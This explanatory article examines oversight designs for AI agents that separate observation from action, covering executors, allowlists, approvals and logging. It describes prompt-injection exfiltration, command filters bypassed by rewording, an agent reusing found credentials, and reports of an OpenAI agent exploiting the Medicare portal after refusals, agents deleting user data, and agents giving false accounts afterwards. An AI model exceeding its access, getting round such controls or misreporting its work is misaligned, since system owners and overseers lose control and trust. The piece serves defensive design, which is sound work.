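# AI agents that observe and recommend: oversight designs that separate observation from action

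## The designs and how they differ

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or restart a server by itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, for an action such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. A program around the model passes the request to another program and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request.

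A tool call succeeds only if the agent's credentials allow it. Credentials are the passwords and keys that a computer system uses to identify who is asking and what they may do. Read access allows an agent to look at a system, while write authority allows it to make changes, which can range from adding a comment to deleting a company's main database. Some oversight designs give an agent only read access, so it can study a system and recommend changes, but a person or another program has to make them. In some of these designs, a human carries out every recommendation. Others use a fixed rule to run low-risk recommendations immediately, and a human reviews only the higher-risk ones.

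An agent with write authority can do damage by mistake, such as by restarting the wrong server, or because an outsider has steered it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a log entry. The model receives its user's instructions and the planted ones as one run of text, and it may follow the planted ones. The harm depends on what the agent can reach. GitHub, a code-hosting company, runs agents on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, where everything in a job shares one trust domain by default. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a rogue agent in that setting can get at authentication secrets and send requests to any address on the network.

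### One incident under four designs

Suppose an online shop's checkout has become slow. The checkout depends on a database with one primary server, which records new orders, and two replicas, which hold copies of the data and answer read requests. The engineer on call hands the problem to an agent. The agent makes twenty read-only tool calls to check response times, the log of slow queries, memory use, and how far each replica lags behind the primary. It finds that one replica has run out of memory and that the primary's disk is failing. It recommends restarting that replica and failing over the primary, which means promoting the healthy replica to replace it.

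The restart is low risk, because the other replica can serve the reads for a minute and no data is at stake. The failover is riskier. Checkout stops taking orders during the switch, any order that the primary accepted but had not yet copied may be lost, and reversing it requires a second failover.

Under **full supervision**, a human approves every action before it runs. The engineer answers twenty-two prompts, one for each of the twenty reads and two changes. The agent usually holds the write credential, and the program around the model waits for approval before passing on each call. A looser version exempts the reads, leaving two prompts.

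In the **advice-only design**, the agent has no write authority and a human carries out every recommendation. The engineer receives one report at the end of the investigation, evaluates it, and types the restart and the failover herself, under her own account. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells an agent that stayed close to this design until recently. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes how it analyses metrics, logs, code changes and deployment history, determines a root cause and proposes a mitigation plan. For investigations, AWS advised customers to grant it only the read permissions it needed. The product gained write permissions on 25 August 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, which the developer Takayama (2026) published three days later, so a vendor can evidently move a product from advising to acting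 in a routine update.

The **propose-and-execute design** also gives the agent only read access, but the engineer no longer types the changes. Instead, the agent writes a proposal, which is a recommended action specified exactly enough for a person or another program to check and run. A proposal must name the operation and the server, so "The replica looks unhealthy, consider a restart" is too vague. An executor, a separate program from the model, has the write authority. It checks the restart against its rules, which allow a replica to restart whenever another replica is healthy, and runs the command. Its rules require human approval for every failover, so the engineer reads the proposal and the evidence behind it, and the executor runs it if she approves.

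GitHub has built a system on this pattern. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, to open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), an agent writes a structured request, and a separate job with permission to write issues creates the issue. This adds only one extra job, according to GitHub's *Permissions*.

A **gated agent** has write authority but must pass a prompt or an automatic check before each action. In the example, an automatic check allows the restart, and the failover triggers a prompt. To the engineer, this can look exactly like propose-and-execute, with a single question about the failover. The difference matters if the agent bypasses the check, for example by writing a script that calls the database's control interface directly. The gated agent's credential still works, so the database executes the command, whereas a read-only agent running the same script gets an error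 message.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building agents, has a setting close to each of these last two. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that one setting pauses the agent before it executes a function, shows the user the function's name and parameters, and asks the user to approve or reject the call. The other, "return of control", hands the function call to the surrounding application, which can validate it, change its parameters, ask a person or reject it. Return of control separates the agent from the action only if the agent has no other credential it could use to act.

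Advice-only and propose-and-execute are both separated designs because the agent can read and propose but has no write authority. Separation concerns who holds the credential, while full supervision concerns how many actions a human approves, so a team could have both by making an executor wait for a human to approve each proposal. The table shows each design in its usual form.

| Design | Who holds write authority | Who executes | What the human sees | When the human sees it |
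|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | The agent | The agent, after a human's approval | Every action, one at a time | Before each action, throughout the task |
| Advice-only | The human | The human | A diagnosis and a set of recommendations | After the investigation, before any change |
| Propose-and-execute | The executor | The executor | Higher-risk proposals with their evidence; a log of the rest | Before a higher-risk change; afterwards for a low-risk one |
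| Gated agent | The agent | The agent, once the check or the human lets it | The actions that the gate holds back | In the middle of the task, when a prompt appears |

### Where recommending sits among the stages of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines in this way long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages at which a machine can take over from a person:

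1. Acquiring information: the agent collects response times and logs.
2. Analysing it: the agent works out that one replica is out of memory.
3. Selecting a decision: the agent settles on a restart.
4. Carrying it out: something sends the restart command.

A designer can choose how much to automate each stage largely independently of the others. In medicine, for instance, a system can make a diagnosis fully automatically, and a doctor can then choose the treatment unaided.

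In all four designs the agent handles the first two stages, although strict full supervision requires the engineer to approve each read. The designs differ at the fourth stage. In advice-only designs, a human does all of it. In propose-and-execute designs, a conventional program carries out the actions, some by rule and others when a human approves them. A gated agent carries out actions itself after passing a check. Under the usual form of full supervision, the agent also carries them out itself, but only after a human consents.

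Recommending belongs to the third stage, which is easy to overlook because "observe and recommend" sounds like a single modest activity. An agent that reports "this replica is out of memory" has stopped at the second stage, while one that reports "restart this replica" has also chosen the restart over adding memory or blocking the slowest queries. The engineer may never hear about those alternatives. A team can leave more of the choice to her by having the agent list several options with the evidence for each. But withholding write authority does not by itself limit the agent's part in the decision. If the agent recommends an unnecessary failover and the engineer runs it with her own credential, the shop still loses the orders.

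### What current guidance recommends

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. To intervene, in their account, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. They also separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone watches how the system behaves over many cases and changes its design. (A third layer enforces regulations and contracts.)

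The engineer who approves or refuses the failover exercises oversight in real time. Whoever wrote the rule that replicas may restart unattended exercised something closer to systemic oversight, deciding on all future restarts in advance. AWS makes a similar point about standing approvals, where a reviewer accepts a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it run without further approval. These arrangements move human judgement from when an action is taken to when permission is granted. Risk-tiered review makes the same trade-off by sending only actions classed as higher-risk to a human.

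Guidance from 2026 mostly favours that trade-off. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and government bodies, worked on the consensus from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its principle on human oversight is that humans cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so humans should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The consensus also accepts monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight as legitimate alongside approval in advance, and it allows teams to relax approval requirements for an agent that has proved reliable. The contributors describe their account of agent practice as exploratory, so it is better evidence of what developers and governments now recommend than of what works.

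AWS gives more operational advice. It warns that sending everything to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, a problem usually called approval fatigue (the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate). Its baseline lets read-only operations run without approval, requires one reviewer for a low-risk write, and demands stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uses different tiers. Low-risk and reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The replica restart would wait for a reviewer under the first scheme and run unattended under the second, so two teams can both follow AWS's advice and give their reviewers quite different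 amounts of work.

Two quantities capture most of that difference. The escalation rate is the share of proposed actions that go to a human. If the restart and the failover are the only proposals, it is 100% under the first scheme and 50% under the second. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or an automatic classifier stops, out of those it is shown. A low escalation rate gives the reviewer less to check, but it also means she never sees a harmful action in the low-risk tier.

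The tiering advice is much less definite about who should hold the credentials. AWS's tiers work for a gated agent as well as for a separated one, because AWS recommends enforcing them at a gateway before the agent can execute, and the agent still does the executing. The Singapore contributors do list least privilege as a separate principle, under which an agent should have only the capabilities its current task requires. That principle points towards read-only access for an agent whose task is to investigate, but it could just as well justify a narrow write credential for one whose task is to repair the database.

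### The claim behind separation

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* is stricter (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools). It requires write permissions to sit in a separate execution context from the AI's reasoning. The two contexts may exchange structured data but may not share credentials or memory. GitHub separates them so that an attacker who takes over the agent gains only read access.

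The stronger claim for separation is that removing an agent's direct ability to act eliminates whole categories of failure, each a class of harm that shares one necessary condition, rather than just making the agent safer on average. For example, an agent can delete the orders table only if it holds a credential that permits deletion. Without that credential, neither a misread log nor a planted instruction can lead the agent to delete the table directly. Better review reduces the number of harmful deletions that get through, but a reviewer with a 90% catch rate still misses one in ten.

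Because the claim is about necessary conditions, one other route to the same harm disproves it for that category. For example, the read credential might permit some writes, the executor's rules might pass a dangerous proposal as low risk, or an engineer might approve one because the agent's diagnosis looked convincing.

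## Where observation ends and action begins

Separation can remove whole categories of failure only if a team can tell which operations are reads and which are changes. A simple definition is that an observation changes nothing outside the agent's own workspace, meaning the conversation, notes and scratch files that only the agent uses. Every other operation is an action. In the slow-checkout example, this definition correctly classifies the twenty reads of logs and metrics as observations, and the restart and the failover as actions.

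A post on EngX, the community site of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, draws a similar line in its practical advice for engineers. It classes summarising, drafting and recommending as advice, and sending, approving, updating and deleting as action, on the grounds that people can easily review advice after the fact, whereas actions are harder to undo. Sorting by verb works for clear cases, but some operations that look like reads still do harm.

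| Operation | Under the simple definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Running a query that scans every order in the live database | Observation, since no record changes | Action once it slows the service for other users |
| Loading a web page whose address contains a customer's private data | Looks like an observation, since the agent only fetches a page | Action: the site's owner receives the data |
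| Opening a confidential file | Observation | Observation only if the agent has permission to see the contents |
| Saving a draft email | Observation in the agent's workspace, action in the user's mailbox | Close to an observation in both places: nobody receives anything and the user can delete it |
| Sending the email | Action | Action |
| Calling a "read" tool that can also run code | Depends on what the code does | Action, unless the team has disabled the code-running part |

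Even a tiny lookup takes some capacity from other users, so how heavy a query is allowed to be is a matter of degree, and a team has to pick a limit on run time or queries per minute. Agents can hit such limits in ordinary work, because an agent that finds nothing in one log tends to query several more. Enough of these queries can overload a monitoring service.

Attackers commonly use web requests to steal data through prompt injection. An attacker plants a sentence in a support ticket that tells the agent to load an image from the attacker's site, with the customer's details added to the end of the address. When the agent requests the image, the attacker's server ordinarily logs the address, so the attacker can read the details there. The agent has in effect sent a message, even though its listed permissions might all be read-only.

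Tools that run code are hard to classify because their names can mislead. In many databases, the standard command for reading records can call a stored function that deletes them. *Read-Only MCP Removes a Failure Class*, a post by the vendor Rhumb, proposes sorting tools into four classes: inspect, write, execute (trigger something whose side effects may be broad) and egress (send information out). The post points out that a system with an inspect-only tool may also include a command line or an open network connection, in which case the system as a whole is not read-only. The post is a vendor's argument and contains no data, but its classes cover both web requests and tools that run code.

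### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows what can go wrong on a task that required only reading. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its models' capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The fullest account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs.

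The portal refused some of its requests too. The agent then found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to list files, read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and create a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. The information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

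No one noticed the breach for almost eight weeks. OpenAI found it on 11 August, in a review of past training and evaluation runs that it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs, and the agency's security team saw the message about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

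Under the simple definition, part of this episode counts as an action only because of the test file. Without it, the portal's files would have been unchanged, and the agent's reading of non-public files would have counted as observation. The harm would have been almost identical, because Services Australia would still have lost control over who could read its files and had to investigate how far the agent had got. A disclosure is also hard to reverse, whereas an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup.

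The case also shows a weakness in defining an agent's authority by its credentials. The agent had no credential for the portal, but the flaw let it in without one, and it wrote a file there.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this let OpenAI warn New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. The federal government has since accepted the recommendations of an urgent review and plans to make companies report immediately when a model acts out of control. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government's statement did not explain what counts as out of control. A rule that covered only changes to systems would miss most of what happened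 at the Medicare portal.

### Two conditions instead of one

A better definition has two conditions. An operation is an observation if it causes:

1. no unapproved change of state in any system outside the agent's workspace, and
2. no unapproved flow of information, whether to the agent or from it to anyone else.

The approval has to come from whoever is responsible for the system or the information. OpenAI had approved the research task, but Services Australia had not given anyone permission to read its internal files.

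The word "unapproved" is there because no read leaves the world completely unchanged. A server logs the request, a file may record when someone last opened it, and a cloud provider adds a fraction of a cent to the bill. The approval in the first condition covers only side effects like these. (Otherwise a deletion would become an observation as soon as a manager signed it off, which is absurd.)

Most of the hard cases now come out correctly. The web request fails because private data reaches a stranger. The confidential file passes if the agent has permission to see it and fails otherwise. A draft passes if the user has agreed to let the agent keep drafts in the mailbox. The heavy query passes below the service owner's limit and fails above it.

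Nobody can classify an operation as observation or action just by looking at it. An agent that runs payroll and an agent that writes advertisements could open the same salary file with the same command, and only the payroll agent would be observing. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible position from the security side in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They say that reads and writes differ in their consequences, but that any request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something needs authorisation.

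The two conditions still don't settle some cases. One is aggregation, where every read is approved but the combination reveals something nobody meant to share. Suppose an agent may read the staff directory, meeting-room bookings and the legal department's spending totals. It might work out from the three together which office the company is about to close. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A team could forbid the agent from combining sources, but that would remove most of what makes an investigating agent useful.

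Hostile text also blurs the line between observation and action. An agent with full permission to read an inbox doesn't change or leak anything by opening a message that contains a prompt injection, yet that message may determine what the agent recommends an hour later. Classifying the message as an unapproved flow into the agent doesn't solve this, because something has to read the message before anyone can approve or refuse its contents.

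An agent may also write a repair script in its own workspace, which counts as observation by either definition, and an engineer may later run it. The agent didn't make the resulting change itself, but the change would not have happened without it.

### Whether a recommendation is an action

The same can be true of any recommendation. Under the two conditions, recommending a failover is an observation, since the agent passes information to an engineer who asked for it. The argument that it is really an action runs as follows:

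1. Whoever settles which outcome occurs has made the decision, even if someone else carries it out.
2. The human reviewer follows the agent's recommendation nearly every time.
3. If she follows it nearly every time, the recommendation settles the outcome and her approval adds almost nothing.
4. So the agent makes the decision, and withholding write authority only changes whose account runs the command.

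A court has accepted a similar argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

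In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's reading (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in granting, refusing or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank would usually be unable to give one.

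The judgment supports premise 1 and applies something like premise 3, but it is a limited authority on agents. The court was interpreting "decision" in a law that protects individuals, so its ruling has no direct bearing on who decides to restart a server. The court also did not hold that the bank had decided nothing.

The usual reply is that a reviewer with real power to refuse still decides, however often she agrees. This is a good reply, because premise 3 confuses agreement with deference. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them harmful. One reviewer approves them all. Another refuses 18 of the harmful ones and approves the rest. Both follow the agent "nearly every time", the first in 100% of cases and the second in 98.2%, but the first catches none of the harmful recommendations and the second catches 90%. A reviewer's approval rate is weak evidence of who is deciding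 unless one also knows how often the advice was bad.

The reply holds only if the reviewer's power to refuse is real. A reviewer may have a button marked "refuse" and still lack the time to check, or fear blame for the delay if she presses it. She may also have no evidence except what the agent selected for its report, which leaves her able to refuse but with no good way of knowing when she should. So a recommendation can in effect decide the outcome, and whether it does in a given team depends on what the reviewer can find out for herself.

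### How far persuasion research carries over

A reviewer with time and authority might still approve a bad recommendation because the agent argued well for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled people argue. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

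The strongest human group consisted of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions of coaching against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

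The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points). Across groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

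In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

Some of this plausibly transfers to an agent's written recommendations. An incident report is also text, and an agent can fill it with dozens of log excerpts and figures faster than an engineer can check them. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but an engineer may approve a failover within minutes of reading the case for it, before the effect has had time to fade.

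These results may not carry over to engineers reviewing an agent's proposals. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to check anything, whereas an engineer can open the log and see whether the replica ran out of memory. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and most diagnostic agents have no such instruction. The experiments also used live conversation, in which the AI could answer objections, and they measured opinions and small donations, not approvals of technical changes. Expertise may also help, although the AI's lead over human persuaders only narrowed from 7.0 to 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue. The study is decent evidence that a long, fact-filled report can persuade people whether or not its facts are right, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would approve a harmful change because of one. The results from limiting the AI's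 length and speed suggest that keeping proposals short might remove some of the advantage, but the researchers did not test that on written recommendations.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

An agent that makes no recommendations can still affect events by predicting them. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, in which a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) treats the general problem mathematically and defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

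A credit score can help cause the default it predicts. A low score may lead a lender to charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Suppose the online shop's agent reports that the primary's disk will be full by Friday. The engineer deletes some old files, and the disk doesn't fill up. Now suppose the agent reports that one replica will fail within the hour. She moves that replica's traffic to the other one, which fails under the extra load, causing the outage she was trying to avoid. In both cases the agent only reported what it expected, but its report changed what happened.

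This makes it hard to judge a forecasting agent by its accuracy. The disk warning was useful, but it turned out false because the engineer acted on it. A forecast that caused the outcome it predicted would count as a success. It is fairer to compare the forecast with what would have happened if nobody had acted on it, but a team can usually observe that only by withholding some forecasts from the people who would respond to them. That is a bad idea when the forecast warns of a preventable failure, such as a disk filling up.

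## How the separation is enforced and which failures it removes

Once a team has decided which operations count as observation, it has to stop the agent from performing any others. Because agents sometimes ignore or lose instructions such as "change nothing", a separated design relies on credentials, permission checks and an executor, all of which sit outside the model. The failover at the online shop shows how these parts work together.

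### From the credential to the log

A database administrator first creates a separate account for the agent, with permission only to read the tables and metrics it needs. The database checks every request against the permissions of the account that sent it, so a deletion from this account fails whatever led the agent to attempt it. The agent should not share an engineer's account, because it could then do everything the engineer can. Such sharing is normal on personal computers, where coding agents run with their user's privileges, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

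The team then writes an allowlist, which names the permitted operations and excludes everything else. sysdesign-wiki's *Allowlisted read-only agent actions* describes the pattern with the example of an AWS design for a troubleshooting assistant. The assistant investigates systems that run on Kubernetes, software for managing groups of servers. It may list resources, describe them, and fetch logs and events. The program that handles its tool calls compares each command with the list and refuses anything that doesn't match. Kubernetes then applies the same limits through the permissions on the assistant's account, so it should block a forbidden command that the program fails to catch.

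The platform's check is the more dependable of the two, because a program that judges commands by their wording is easy to get around. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter failed because it checked a command's text rather than its effect. For example, a filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. In 77 reports, some of which overlap with those 52, rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the shell, the text interface through which it could run any other program. An allowlist is safer than a list of banned commands, but attackers have made permitted commands write files by adding arguments. A permission check in the database or file system works however the agent words its command. People tend to publish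 dramatic failures, so these reports show how agents get past limits but not how often.

When the agent wants something changed, it writes a proposal. For the failover, five fields cover what the engineer and the executor need.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Target | The orders database: its primary server and replica 2 |
| Current state | The primary is reporting disk errors; replica 2 is healthy and two seconds behind |
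| Exact change | Stop the primary from accepting orders, then promote replica 2 |
| Reason | The disk errors, with links to the log entries |
| Undo plan | A second failover after someone replaces the disk; orders that the primary had not copied may be lost |

The exact change should be an operation from the executor's own list, with its settings filled in. A free-form command is riskier because a reviewer often can't tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine command to build a project that contains a malicious component. The approval prompt shows only the build command, but a script in the component reads the user's login key and changes her settings.

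An agent that edits files can show the reviewer the change itself instead of describing it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's edits, holding them back until the user commits them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents spotted and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. This is good evidence that staging works for files. Staging is hard to apply to a failover, because nobody can make a trial copy of a live checkout with its customers.

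The proposal goes into a queue. The agent can add entries but can't edit, approve or reorder them, so the text the engineer reads stays fixed while the agent keeps investigating. A team can also cap the number of waiting proposals, so that a malfunctioning agent can't make the failover proposal hard to find by adding forty proposed restarts.

The engineer's approval should apply only to the exact proposal she read. One method uses a hash, a short code computed from the proposal's text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The system stores the hash with her approval, and the executor recomputes the hash and compares the two before acting. An agent with approval to promote replica 2 then can't substitute replica 1, which has run out of memory. The approval should also work only once and expire after, say, ten minutes, since a failover that made sense at 10:00 may be unnecessary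 by noon.

Conditions can change even in ten minutes, so the executor checks the system again immediately before acting. It gets replica 2's current lag from the database and ignores the figure in the proposal. If the lag has grown from two seconds to five minutes, a failover could lose five minutes of orders, so the executor sends the proposal back. Ideally the check and the change should be one indivisible operation, because otherwise conditions could change between them.

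A fresh check also catches mistakes about the current state. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as though it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files one at a time into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. An executor that checked for the folder before each move would have stopped at the first file.

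The executor now runs the failover with its own credential, which should cover only the operations on its list. The executor doesn't need a language model and is safer without one, because a program that only checks fields against rules can't follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the "reason" field.

The executor is vulnerable to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A junior employee who isn't allowed to order a failover could ask the agent to investigate, and the executor might then run the failover. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human and stay within the authority that person delegated. In practice, the executor has to check who requested the work, whether that person is allowed to order the change, and who approved it.

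Every step goes into a log that the agent can't alter. Refused commands belong there too, since a refusal suggests that the model invented the command or that someone planted it. Vanlightly recommends journaling, a database technique in which a program records each operation before carrying it out, so that a person can later work out what to reverse. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for the log. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish how an agent reacted to the damage, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

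### Instructions and enforced limits

Telling an agent not to delete anything adds an instruction to the text the model receives, which makes the model less likely to write a deletion command. Giving the agent a credential that can't delete anything sets an enforced limit. This has no effect on what the model writes, but the database will refuse every deletion command it produces.

Agents failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and the instruction had dropped out of the model's input in 28, with some reports involving both. Instructions can drop out because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the program around the model compresses the earlier part into a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may omit the instruction.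 A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that was missing from its input.

A restriction built into the agent's own software is stronger than an instruction, though it can still have bugs. Cursor, a coding agent, has a Plan Mode marketed as read-only until the user approves a plan. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits in December 2025. An agent had deleted files and shut down running programs after the user told it to run nothing. Crane is an aggrieved customer who wrote the post the day after Cursor deleted his company's database, but the bug he describes is an ordinary software fault. A read-only credential would still have applied if the mode had failed.

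*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of everything an application's agents may do, including the points where they must wait for a human. Software between the agents and their tools enforces the specification and records what happens, so the limits don't depend on an agent's "self-restraint". The prototype shows that the main mechanisms can run, but not how many failures they would prevent.

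### The argument for elimination

The case that separation removes a failure category altogether has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm in question, such as deleting the orders table, requires write authority.
2. The model has no write authority.
3. Something outside the model enforces that limit.
4. So an error by the model alone cannot cause the harm.

If the premises are true, the conclusion holds for any model, so the team doesn't need to estimate how often the model goes wrong. That is an advantage over better training or instructions, whose effect the team has to measure for each new model. But the premises describe a particular installation, where any of them can be false.

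Withholding write authority prevents an agent from causing specific harms, such as deletion, overwriting or payment, but not from harming the business in general. An agent with only read access can't delete the orders table, but it can lose the business an hour of orders by running enough heavy queries to stall the checkout. Vanlightly also points out that agents that only gather information can cause damage, because people and other programs act on what they report.

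The design assumes that the agent has no write authority, but it is easy to grant that authority by mistake. An administrator may assign the wrong role or forget that the agent's account belongs to a group with wider powers. If the agent shares an account with a reporting tool, anyone who later gives the tool write permission also gives it to the agent.

Giving an agent a read-only account isn't enough if the agent can find a credential that allows writes. It may read a password in a settings file, log in with it, and make changes, even though no one has changed the agent's permissions. To check for this, a team can log in as the agent, search everything the agent can read, and try a harmless write with each credential they find. The team has to repeat the test because someone may later save a new password in a file the agent can read.

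The limit may also sit somewhere the agent can change it. An allowlist is outside the model, but if it is stored in a file the agent can edit, the agent can remove the restriction. Even a limit outside the agent's control can fail, as one did in 2026 when an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal without a credential.

An agent without write authority can't make changes alone, but it can still cause them by proposing them. How much it can cause depends on what the executor does with its proposals. If the executor has no operation for deleting a table, the agent can't get the table deleted through it, even by persuading the engineer. If the executor can delete a table but requires the engineer's approval, the agent's mistake does damage only when the engineer also makes a mistake. If the executor automatically runs any proposal that meets a rule, the agent's mistake in such a proposal is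 enough to do damage.

The separation therefore removes a category of failure only for actions outside the automatic low-risk lane. Inside the lane, the agent effectively has write authority over whatever the rule permits.

The shop's rule for restarts, which requires another replica to be healthy, can fail. "Healthy" might mean only that the server still answers requests. If the agent confuses the two replicas, it may propose restarting replica 2, which is working normally. Replica 1 has run out of memory but still answers requests, so the proposal meets the rule and the executor restarts replica 2. Every customer's read request now goes to replica 1. The only human mistake came before the incident, when the rule's author defined "healthy" too loosely.

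### Which failures separation removes

The table compares a separated design with an agent that has write authority and is restrained only by its instructions. "Removed" means that a model error alone can no longer cause the harm. Except in the row on the low-risk lane, the entries assume that the action falls outside that lane.

| Failure category | Effect of separation | Reason, and what remains |
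|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion | Removed | The platform refuses the agent's command. A human can still approve a mistaken deletion |
| Injected write commands | Removed | The agent may follow the planted instruction, but its command fails. The attacker can still try for a harmful proposal |
| Privilege escalation (gaining authority that nobody granted) | Made less likely | The agent starts with less authority, but may find a stronger credential or a security flaw |
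| Leaks through reading | Untouched | The agent still reads private data and may have a way to send it out |
| Wrong advice that a human approves | Made less likely | Bad advice does harm only if the reviewer misses the error. If she approves everything, nothing has improved |
| Harm from delay | Newly created | Damage continues while a proposal waits for approval |
| Errors in the low-risk lane | Untouched | The executor runs any proposal that meets the rule |
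| Several harmless steps that add up to harm | Untouched | Each step can pass its check separately |

An attack on the coding assistant Cline, described by Krebs on Security (2026) from an analysis by the security firm Grith, shows why injected commands depend on the agent's authority to act. Cline had an agent that sorted bug reports, and anyone on GitHub could trigger it by filing one. In January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get the package into an official update, which installed a rogue copy of an agent called OpenClaw on thousands of systems.

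Sorting bug reports doesn't require permission to install software. A read-only agent might still have followed the instruction in the title, but the installation would have failed. The attacker could have tried to get the package installed through a proposal instead, but that would have worked only if a careless reviewer approved it or a bad rule in the low-risk lane let it through.

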